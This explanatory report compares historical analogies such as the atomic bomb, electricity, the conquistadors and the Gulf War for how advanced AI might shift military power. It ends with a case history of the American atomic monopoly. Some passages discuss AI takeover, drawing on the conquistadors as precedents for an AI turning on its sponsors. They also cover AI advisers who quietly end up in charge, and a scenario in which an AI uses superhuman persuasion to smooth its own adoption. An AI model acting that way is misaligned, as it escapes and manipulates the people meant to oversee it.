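# Atomic bomb, electricity or conquistadors: historical analogies for advanced military AI

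## The disagreement and the terms needed to follow it

Historical analogies for military AI compare past changes in military power with the changes that artificial intelligence may bring. Nobody has yet fought a war using AI far more capable than people, so predictions of its effect on the balance of power rely largely on precedent. Some writers choose episodes in which one side quickly gained a large military advantage, such as the building of the atomic bomb, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, and the launch of the British battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906. Others choose technologies that spread slowly throughout society, including the armed forces, such as electricity, the combustion engine and the computer.

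Historical analogies for advanced military AI can differ widely. Dan Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if only one country had superintelligence, it could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how armed forces take up new weapons, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon".

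Both statements could be true. Horowitz limited his to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, like the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and to roughly the two decades after he wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a far more capable machine, held by one state and none of its rivals. They grant that AI reaches into virtually every sector, but they object that the electricity comparison underplays the danger, and they prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of AI is coming and how soon, which the history of electricity or the Spanish conquest can't settle. History is more useful for the narrower question of what happens to military power once a new capability exists.

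This report calls one side AI-risk writers (authors concerned mainly with catastrophe or concentrated power from very capable AI) and the other defense analysts (scholars and officials who study military innovation, strategy and procurement). The groups are loosely defined and share members. For example, Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding wrote the main study of how electricity changed armed forces, *Engines of Power* (2021), while Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the home of much early work on the risks of superintelligence. By the time the journal version appeared in 2023, he was at the AI company DeepMind. Defense analysts also disagree with each other. Ding and Dafoe wrote partly to dispute Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries.

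The choice of precedent has some influence on policy, though it is easy to overrate. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including "critical strategic asset", modelled on nuclear weapons, and "generally enabling technology", modelled on electricity and the combustion engine. It also describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read of crime as a "beast" recommended policing more often than people who read of it as a "virus", though a majority of both groups recommended it. Another analogy often used in AI policy is a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares that framing, with its single finish line and single victor, to the space race and the nuclear buildup.

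### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. One such system could plan a supply convoy, repair a radar's software and translate an intercepted message. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level ability to a new form of transhuman life. City Journal reported that in the last days of 2025 some technology commentators decided AGI had already arrived under one common definition, which requires AI to match people at most economically valuable tasks.

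Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. For example, a superintelligent system could finish in a year weapons research that would take the best human laboratories decades. Some military writing, including *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, does not distinguish superintelligence from AGI. Evidence that AGI will arrive soon is then mistaken for evidence about a much stronger kind of AI.

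A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has many uses in many sectors, and yields its full benefits only when other things change with it. Electricity is the standard example. Ding and Dafoe exclude screws because, although nearly every industry uses them, their only use is to fasten things. They also exclude aircraft engines, which improved for decades and mattered enormously in war but had too few distinct uses.

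The "other things" in that definition are complementary changes, meaning the further inventions, skills and reorganizations that a technology needs before it has its full effect. A factory owner who replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after owners removed the shafts and belts that had carried power from the central engine and gave each machine its own motor, a change that also depended on better machine tools.

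Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others, between countries or within an organization. In an example from Horowitz, railways, rifles and the telegraph had reached every country in Europe at about the same time by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. Adoption lag is this kind of delay between a technology's first practical use and its widespread effective use. The lag can be long, as it was for the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies developed it into a mobile airfield. By Horowitz's account, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades as of 2018 and was only starting to become competent.

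Finally, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The usual historical candidate is the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though it is debatable whether that example qualifies. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term relative to the holder's situation, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It also notes that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them. A state could have enough missiles to ruin every rival and still be unable to govern any of them.

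Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly", which is close in meaning to Bostrom's term. They use "subnuclear dominance" for a weaker outcome, in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance would still be a very large change in world politics, and a historical precedent that falls short of strategic monopoly may fit it well.

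### What an analogy can prove

An argument from analogy has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. A source case resembles a target case in some known respects, the source case has a further feature, and therefore the target case probably or plausibly has that feature too. Here are the two opening statements in that form:

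| | Conquistadors | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | Spanish forces against the Aztecs | Electricity as it entered industry and armed forces |
| Target case | A state that alone holds superintelligence | Narrow AI in armed forces |
| Shared feature | One side is far more capable than the other | Many uses, and no single military purpose |
| Inference | The stronger side overwhelms its rivals | The effect depends on how organizations adopt it |

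Counting resemblances does not show whether an argument from analogy is good. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These resemblances were real, but that left open whether they had much to do with life. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse therefore required that the shared feature be causally linked to the inferred one in the source case, and that the target have no known difference that would break the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats her causal condition as somewhat too strict, since a strong statistical correlation can also support an analogy, but the condition seems about right for military precedents.

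People use historical precedents for different purposes, and much of the argument over AI comes from confusing them. The least demanding use is as an existence proof, a single case showing that something can happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used the conquistadors this way. He had repeatedly encountered the assumption that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called the Spanish and Portuguese conquests counterexamples to that model. One sound counterexample is enough to refute a general rule about how conquest works, but Kokotajlo added that the cases prove nothing about AI.

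A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including the forgotten failures. When a listener asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. He has a partial defense against the charge of picking his cases. Knowing only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that similar stories would turn up from the same period, and about twenty minutes of searching produced a third, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. But a search for conquerors does not provide a count of the failures, which is needed to calculate a base rate.

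The remaining use of an analogy is to describe a mechanism, a chain of causes that could operate again. The electrified factory is a strong case here because historians can explain why the gains came late. The building, the machine tools and the layout all had to change. The same chain may not hold for AI. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but an AI that does skilled engineering might make some of the complementary changes itself. Hesse's test is meant to catch this kind of difference. With the conquests, by contrast, the event is well established but its cause is disputed. Kokotajlo credits better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill, while readers of his essay objected that Old World diseases were the main cause. If the readers are right, a few hundred Spaniards with many local allies still brought down an empire, but the reason they could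 do it has no obvious counterpart in software.

### A state with AI, or an AI by itself

Writers often switch between two target cases without saying so. In one, a state uses powerful AI against other states. In the other, the AI acts for itself, against the wishes of the people who built it. The conquistadors have been used as an analogy for both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to a nation and treat loss of control over AI as a separate danger, while Kokotajlo compares them to an AI.

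The switch changes which facts matter. The comparison with a nation works only if the Spanish had an overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo wants to show that takeover does not require godlike technology, so his argument depends on the advantage having been modest, "better but not that much better". An accurate history of the conquest can hardly support both readings equally.

A state and an AI acting alone also start from different positions. A state begins with territory, an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, but its rivals can threaten its cities. An AI may begin with no property and a need to hide, though it has no cities to threaten. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, as a possible example of decisive strategic advantage. Grace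 replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate by the same route.

Of the usual precedents, only the conquests involve an agent who might turn on its sponsor. Cortés sailed in defiance of his superiors and defeated the force they sent to arrest him. Bombs and dynamos have no aims of their own, so those cases are mainly relevant to states. Both kinds of analogy can also apply to the same scenario. Kokotajlo imagines a human faction that wins a war with the help of AI advisers and then discovers that the advisers are in charge.

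### Five questions for any precedent

Whichever target a writer has in mind, the usefulness of a precedent depends on a handful of facts about it.

1. How large was the jump? The measure is the gap between the new capability and what rivals already had. A brilliant invention may add little if the old equipment did nearly the same job.

2. How long did the lead last? Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers while only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

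3. What did a rival need in order to copy it? The answer might be a stolen design, a scarce material, a great deal of money or an entire industry. Horowitz expects technologies with a commercial market to spread faster than purely military ones such as stealth. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military which has bought one dynamo has not electrified.

4. Which complementary changes did it need? For AI in the civilian economy, *AGI is not a milestone* lists useful products, trained workers, reorganized firms, and new laws and norms. Armed forces have their own versions, down to the question of which officers win promotion.

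5. Did the holder turn the lead into control? The definition of decisive strategic advantage contains the words "if it chooses to", and a holder may not choose to. It may also fail to see how far ahead it is, or find that the new weapon can destroy an enemy's cities without making anyone in them obey.

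## The two theories that the analogies are meant to support

The argument that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage begins with AI becoming good enough to do AI research. The first laboratory to reach that point gets further ahead of its rivals. Its AI then produces many military inventions at about the same time, and the state that controls them can dominate other states. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, and most of the numbers used in the argument come from later writers on AI risk.

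Defense analysts have a different theory, about how an invention changes the balance of power. An armed force has to pay for the invention, work out what it is for and reorganize around it. Many fail, including some of the richest, so the first country to invent something may gain less than the first to use it well.

The two theories need different evidence, which explains much of the choice of precedents. To show that a technological lead can overturn the balance of power, a writer needs a case in which only one side had the technology, such as the atomic bomb in 1945. The theory that organization decides who benefits needs a case in which several states had the same technology but some used it better than others, such as the aircraft carrier. A good example of one theory does not refute the other.

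### From automated research to a widening lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest early version of the AI-risk argument. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI and published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays.

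One of the essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from the observation that AI researchers do their whole job on a computer. They read papers, think of experiments, write code and interpret the results. An AI could do all of this without hands or lab equipment, and once one system can do it, the company can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory.

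Aschenbrenner estimates that research would go ten times faster, not a million times, because all the copies would have to share the computing power needed for experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck. Better algorithms had been making AI roughly three times more efficient each year, so ten years of progress at that rate comes to a factor of about 100,000. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make that much progress in a year or less, and compares the result to the jump from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4 in 2023. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the same possibility and stresses that software gains could come especially fast because they don't require building new hardware first.

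Aschenbrenner uses rough arithmetic to answer the usual objection that the burst would die out because ideas get harder to find. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If automated researchers repeated that hundredfold gain, the laboratory could run 100 times as many of them on the same chips. It would need only ten times as many to achieve the next hundredfold gain, so progress would sustain itself.

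This calculation leaves out computing power. The laboratories were buying far more of it during those four years, so the extra staff can't account for all the progress. Aschenbrenner reports a related objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the most advanced AI, and answered that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and don't know what the laboratories know. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much computing power matters.

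Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They track a multiplier, which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. In March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4 because computing power and human judgment about what to try next limit its progress. By August, China is two months behind, and its multiplier is 10 while the American one is 25, mainly because China has fewer chips.

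At a multiplier of 25, two months of work produces about as much progress as four years at the old pace. If both countries would have progressed equally fast without AI, each further month adds 25 months of progress for the United States and 10 for China, so the gap grows by 15 months.

The lead widens only while there are large improvements left to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a high multiplier also brings the leader to the limits of a line of research sooner. AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust in about three to five weeks what human researchers would have exhausted in five to ten years. The leader then has to stop there, and the slower rival can catch up.

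In November 2025, the authors clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. But the first step of the argument is no longer just a thought experiment. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, laboratories and investors were increasingly organizing around the possibility that AI would soon improve itself.

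### Many inventions at once

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lead in AI could become a lead in weapons because superintelligence would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The possible results they list include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that reveal every submarine and mobile missile launcher, and a missile defense good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack.

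It matters that these would arrive together. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in his series, Aschenbrenner grants that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. A country that is behind in everything couldn't do that. There is some evidence that AI leads are broad. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that the most advanced models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the group that crosses one important threshold first will probably cross many others first too.

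Pruet and colleagues also give the clearest example of what faster science would mean for a military plan. If AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, the next ten years would bring a century's worth of progress. In 2040, navies could then have sensors they would otherwise have expected in 2130.

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. The authors estimate that before the last one first deploys, the science of finding submarines will be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retires. This implies a retirement date of around 2080. By the same arithmetic, the sensors that the submarine's designers had to worry about for its final year would be possible in 2035.

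The example is serious because three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines as a central part of their nuclear deterrent. The mechanism is also plausible. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they need to be very cold. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and would be easier to use at sea, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

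The tenfold figure is a supposition, and the authors avoid making forecasts. It also applies only to science. Somebody would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across an ocean and connect them to forces that could act on a signal, and the example doesn't account for the time this would take.

Experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science that much. Pruet and colleagues quote the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, again a factor of ten. They contrast this with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that scientists could hold on to a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it.

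### What a lead would be worth

The submarine example involves only one country. With two, the technological gap depends on how long the first is alone in having faster science. Each year that it advances at ten times its rival's pace, it gains nine years. In general, if the speed-up is *m* and the lead lasts *L* years, the gap is (*m* − 1) × *L* years. A two-year lead at a tenfold speed-up therefore produces an eighteen-year gap.

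Aschenbrenner's main precedent for a gap of this size is the Gulf War of 1991. He puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's equipment improved on familiar technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and gunsights that worked at night and in dust.

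He concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be equally decisive. At a tenfold speed-up, those leads are worth between 9 and 27 years, so only the longer ones match his precedent. He also writes that a lead of only months could be enough. For three months to be worth twenty years, military technology would have to advance about eighty times faster than before, which is a much stronger claim than the one he defends for AI research. He more plausibly suggests that a short lead could bring victory directly, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, without any new weapons.

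Another problem with the Gulf War comparison is that the coalition's lead consisted of equipment that factories had already built and crews had trained with for years, while Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, like the submarine example, concerns what scientists know how to make. A country that acquired twenty years' worth of designs in two years would still have to build the weapons and train crews to use them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges "many frictions" but expects robot factories to reduce them.

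If the gap did become real equipment, AI-risk writers think that equipment could defeat even a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner imagines tiny drones that find and sabotage missiles before anyone can launch them. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the leading country gains a decisive advantage "by default", and its rivals must then fight, make a deal or effectively surrender. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, compares this position to having nuclear weapons when nobody else does, and adds that the holder might manage a bloodless change of regime. Hendrycks and colleagues share much of this reasoning but expect rivals to sabotage the leading project before it gets that far.

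Nobody can test whether a large gap in military science that opened within a couple of years would let one state dominate another, so the argument relies heavily on the conquistadors and the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner cites Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque to show that an advantage can be decisive without being godlike. Saying that such an advantage would be decisive "by default" is a much stronger claim, and supporting it would require a base rate for how often such advantages have been decisive.

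### Money and organization

Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain major innovations in how armed forces fight. The theory rests on two requirements.

The first obstacle is money, and the amount needed depends on what each unit costs and on whether commercial industry already makes the underlying technology. When money is the main obstacle, wealthy powers adopt the innovation and poor ones can't, as with large aircraft carriers.

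The other requirement is organizational change. Some innovations help an armed force do its existing job better, but others threaten its idea of what its main job is or the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The most powerful military may find these the hardest to adopt, because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting. In Horowitz's theory, this is a key way for the balance of power to shift. His standard example is the Royal Navy, whose attachment to battleships kept it from seeing what its own carriers could do. Money and determination don't guarantee success, as the Soviet Union showed when it spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

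Horowitz's 2018 article includes two American cases that involve AI or something close to it. Project Maven used algorithms to search drone video. It was fairly easy to introduce because automating this work took nothing away from any high-status group of officers. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. The American military did not fund its further development, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance.

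He left open which countries AI would favor. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes much less hardware, and software is easy to copy. If the best military AI comes from commercial products, the first country to use it won't stay ahead for long. If it comes from secret military research, or needs more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders could pull further ahead.

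That flexibility is also a weakness, because it is much easier to say that a navy lacked the capacity to adopt a new weapon after the event than before it. Horowitz acknowledges this danger for explanations based on an organization's culture, since often the only proof that a military could adopt something is that it did. He also writes that his theory needs adapting before anyone applies it to a technology as immature as AI was in 2018.

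The people Pruet and colleagues interviewed often took a similar view. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that can't absorb the technology to someone sitting in front of a feast with his jaw wired shut. Ding and Dafoe's theory of general-purpose technology also predicts a slow and broad effect, though they put more weight on the wider economy.

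Some writers for a military audience disagree. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* predicts AGI within a decade and urges the military profession to help the "Free World" win the race to it.

### Horowitz's objections to a decisive AGI

Horowitz's 2018 article set aside the question of what happens if AI becomes far more general. He took up that question in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, after serving as a senior Pentagon official. He has three main objections to the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins.

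**AGI may have no single moment of arrival.** AI might keep getting better, and people might still be arguing in fifteen years about whether it counts as AGI. In that case, there would be no sudden jump in military power.

This objection works against one version of the AI-risk argument, but gradual progress in AI can still have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks attractive at first but turns out badly several decisions later. Suppose a commander moves supplies forward to support an easy advance, and finds six decisions later that the move has exposed them. An AI planner that can look only five decisions ahead makes this mistake, while one that can look seven ahead avoids it and can lure an opponent into it. The improvement from five to seven may be small, but it can change who wins.

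**The first country to make a breakthrough may not be the first to use it.** Horowitz worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while the American government is slow to use it, because of its bureaucracy, its budgeting and its relations with Congress. China might then benefit sooner even if it makes the same advances later. Suppose an American laboratory makes a discovery two years before a Chinese one. If the Pentagon needs six years to put it into service and the Chinese military needs three, China has the weapon a year earlier.

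**Developing AGI second may still be worthwhile.** Horowitz argued this when explaining why China would be unlikely to start a war to stop an American AGI. An attacker would have to be almost certain that the first AGI would cancel out everything its rivals had, probably including their nuclear deterrent, and that catching up was impossible. A government with any doubt about either would have good reason to wait and copy. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that the Soviet Union took about three years to follow the American hydrogen bomb, while the Chinese company DeepSeek took about three months to follow American AI models.

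Copying an AI system would also be more valuable than copying a bomb, because the copy can do research. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and China uses it to speed up its own work. Six months later China is still progressing at half the American pace, because it has far fewer chips to run the model on. The value of second place may therefore depend more on computing power than on secrets.

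Horowitz expects that AGI would lead to many breakthroughs if it were like having "10,000 Einsteins" who never tire. He mentions better batteries for laser weapons and new ways to find submarines, but doubts that anyone can know in advance which breakthroughs will come, or when. On this point he is closer to the AI-risk writers than the usual contrast between the camps suggests.

### Whether AI can supply the complementary changes

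Both camps accept that the need for complementary changes delayed earlier technologies. They disagree about whether AI can make those changes itself. If it can, the long delays with electricity and the aircraft carrier are weak evidence about AI, because AI would remove the cause of those delays. If it can't, even a large lead in AI research may give little advantage in any war that starts soon afterwards.

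Aschenbrenner treats this premise more carefully than his conclusions. He accepts the economists' point that when machines take over most of a job, the rest becomes the bottleneck, but he argues that AI research is unusual because AI could do all of it. AI research could then race ahead even while human barbers still cut people's hair. That is a reasonable answer for AI research, but weapons also need test ranges, factories and trained crews.

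A hypothetical weapon might take ten years to go from first idea to service, with seven years for design and analysis and three for testing, manufacture and training. If AI cut the seven years to almost nothing, the other three would remain, so the whole program would go only a little over three times faster. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to shorten the physical and human parts too.

Some complementary changes are intellectual work, such as writing software to connect a new sensor to an old ship or planning a supply system around drones. The AI-risk writers have a strong case here, because very capable AI would be good at such work. AI can also replace a skill that soldiers would otherwise need to learn. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defense editor, said in the ChinaTalk interview that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while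 AI guidance over the final stretch raised this above 80 percent after about half an hour of training.

Physical production is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots mainly lack good software, which AI researchers could write, and that physical limits would add a few years at most. He admits that real-world tests are slower than simulated ones, and that people would have to build the first robots before robots could build more. But a few years is as long as the whole lead in most of these scenarios. If the rival is two years behind and the first robot factories take three years to build, the leader may still have no decisive weapons when the rival gets similar AI.

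Other changes require somebody's permission. A legislature has to move money, and senior officers have to accept that a different kind of officer will be promoted. AI could recommend all this, but it has no authority to order it. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon is still slow to bring in OpenBrain's systems in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. In the version of the story where the race continues, the delay later disappears. Officials are afraid of China and impressed by the AI's test results, and the AI uses superhuman planning and persuasion to make sure its own introduction goes smoothly.

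Fear of a rival does drive change, and Aschenbrenner also expects competition to remove obstacles to military production. History only partly supports this, since the Royal Navy had dangerous rivals and still misjudged the carrier. A superhuman adviser in the 1920s might have explained exactly what carriers were for, but the admirals would still have had to believe it and give up battleships. *AI 2027* assumes that people in their position would be persuaded. Adoption-capacity theory gives reasons to doubt this, though all of its evidence comes from cases with human advisers.

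A country might also avoid the problem by using AI in ways that need little adoption. A small team with a superhuman hacking system would not have to reorganize an army, so Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario challenges the defense analysts' theory more than his drone armies do. Horowitz thinks people overestimate cyberweapons. He points out that Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, was extremely hard to carry out, and that important networks are already well defended, but his evidence again concerns attacks that people designed.

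Other AI-risk writers concede more to the analysts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that successful adoption will be a determining factor in national strength, and that technical fixes alone won't solve the problem of reorganizing armed forces. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force decisions on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". In that argument, slow institutions are dangerous because governments would have little time to respond, whereas Horowitz sees the same slowness as a reason to expect that AGI won't transform military power overnight.

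Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that people and organizations adopt new technology slowly even when the technology itself improves fast. With Rishi Bommasani, they set out a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change among people and organizations than on AI's abilities. Their position is useful because it shows that someone can accept the first step of the AI-risk argument almost entirely and still reject the last, although the two claims are often made together.

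### What theory cannot settle

The two theories have more of their structure in common than the analogies suggest. They mostly differ over quantities, such as how much AI speeds up military science, how long only the leader has that speed-up, and how much of the work of building and using a weapon AI can take over. With a fiftyfold speed-up and a three-year lead, even a clumsy military might become unbeatable. With a threefold speed-up and a six-month lead, the leader's military technology would be only one year ahead, and ordinary differences in competence would matter more. Pruet and colleagues call the present range of uncertainty "so large as to be unhelpful", and further argument won't narrow it much.

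History can show how long badly frightened armed forces took to turn a new invention into usable power, how quickly their rivals copied it, and whether a government with a clear lead was able or willing to exploit it. On all three questions, AI-risk writers rely most on the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. We can't use history to measure how fast AI will do research.

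## Case history: the atomic bomb and the American monopoly

People draw two lessons for AI from the atomic bomb. One is about the Manhattan Project as a way of organizing research, in which a government gathers the best scientists, gives them enormous resources and gets a new technology years before anyone else. The other is about the bomb as a jump in military power and what the United States could do while no other country had one.

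The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has called for a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons between superintelligence and nuclear weapons, but they oppose the commission's plan. They argue that satellites would easily find a giant computing site in the desert, that many of the researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

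### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the project in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. More people than that worked on it in total, because many left and were replaced.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total cost of $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945. At its height, the project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The B-29, the bomber that carried the atomic bombs to Japan, cost more, at about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

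The project was mostly a construction program for a new industry. More than 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Less than 8 percent went to science. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research and development cost $70 million.

Leading AI companies likewise spend far more on computing power than on researchers, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Other features of the Manhattan Project are harder to reproduce. Its only customer was a government at war, and enemy bombers could not reach its plants in Tennessee. Its scientists worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation", as an article from West Point's Modern War Institute puts it, while much recent progress in AI has come from models that companies released openly.

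### One bomb and one fire raid

On the night of March 9, 1945, 279 B-29s dropped nearly 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed roughly 100,000 people, though estimates vary. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6 destroyed less than 5 square miles and killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people within about four months.

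The first atomic attack was no more destructive than the worst conventional one, but for the first time one aircraft did that much damage with one bomb. Weight for weight, the bomb was thousands of times as powerful as ordinary explosives. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated that doing the same physical damage to Hiroshima with conventional bombs would have taken about 220 B-29s.

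Atomic bombs made air defense much harder. Defenders can soon stop a conventional bombing campaign by shooting down a tenth of the bombers on every raid, but if they shoot down nine out of ten aircraft carrying atomic bombs, the tenth can still destroy a city.

The bomb therefore greatly increased the damage one aircraft could do, but how much it added to American military power overall depended on how many bombs the United States had.

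### How many bombs the United States had

The monopoly lasted from the New Mexico test until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official size of the American stockpile for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

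| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined power, in thousands of tons of TNT | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

Both series show that the United States had few bombs for most of the monopoly, and that the number rose quickly just as the monopoly was ending. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

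The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that one atomic bomb was worth 220 B-29 loads. By that rough measure, the 13 bombs of 1947 were worth about 2,900 loads. American crews flew about 1,600 bombing sorties against Japanese cities during ten days in March 1945. At that rate, the wartime bomber force would have needed about 18 days to do as much damage as the entire 1947 arsenal could, and nearly eight months to match the arsenal of 1949.

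Even these figures overstate the arsenal's strength, because the "bombs" were mostly sets of parts. A well-trained team needed two days to put one together, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. At the start of 1948, the Air Force had 32 working aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, all at one base in New Mexico, and six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the Soviet cities on the target list were so far away that the crews could not have returned.

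The crews might also have missed their targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and from a realistic height. "Not one airplane finished that mission as briefed," LeMay said. Of 303 simulated bomb runs, two-thirds missed by more than 7,000 feet, too far for the bombs of that time to have damaged the target.

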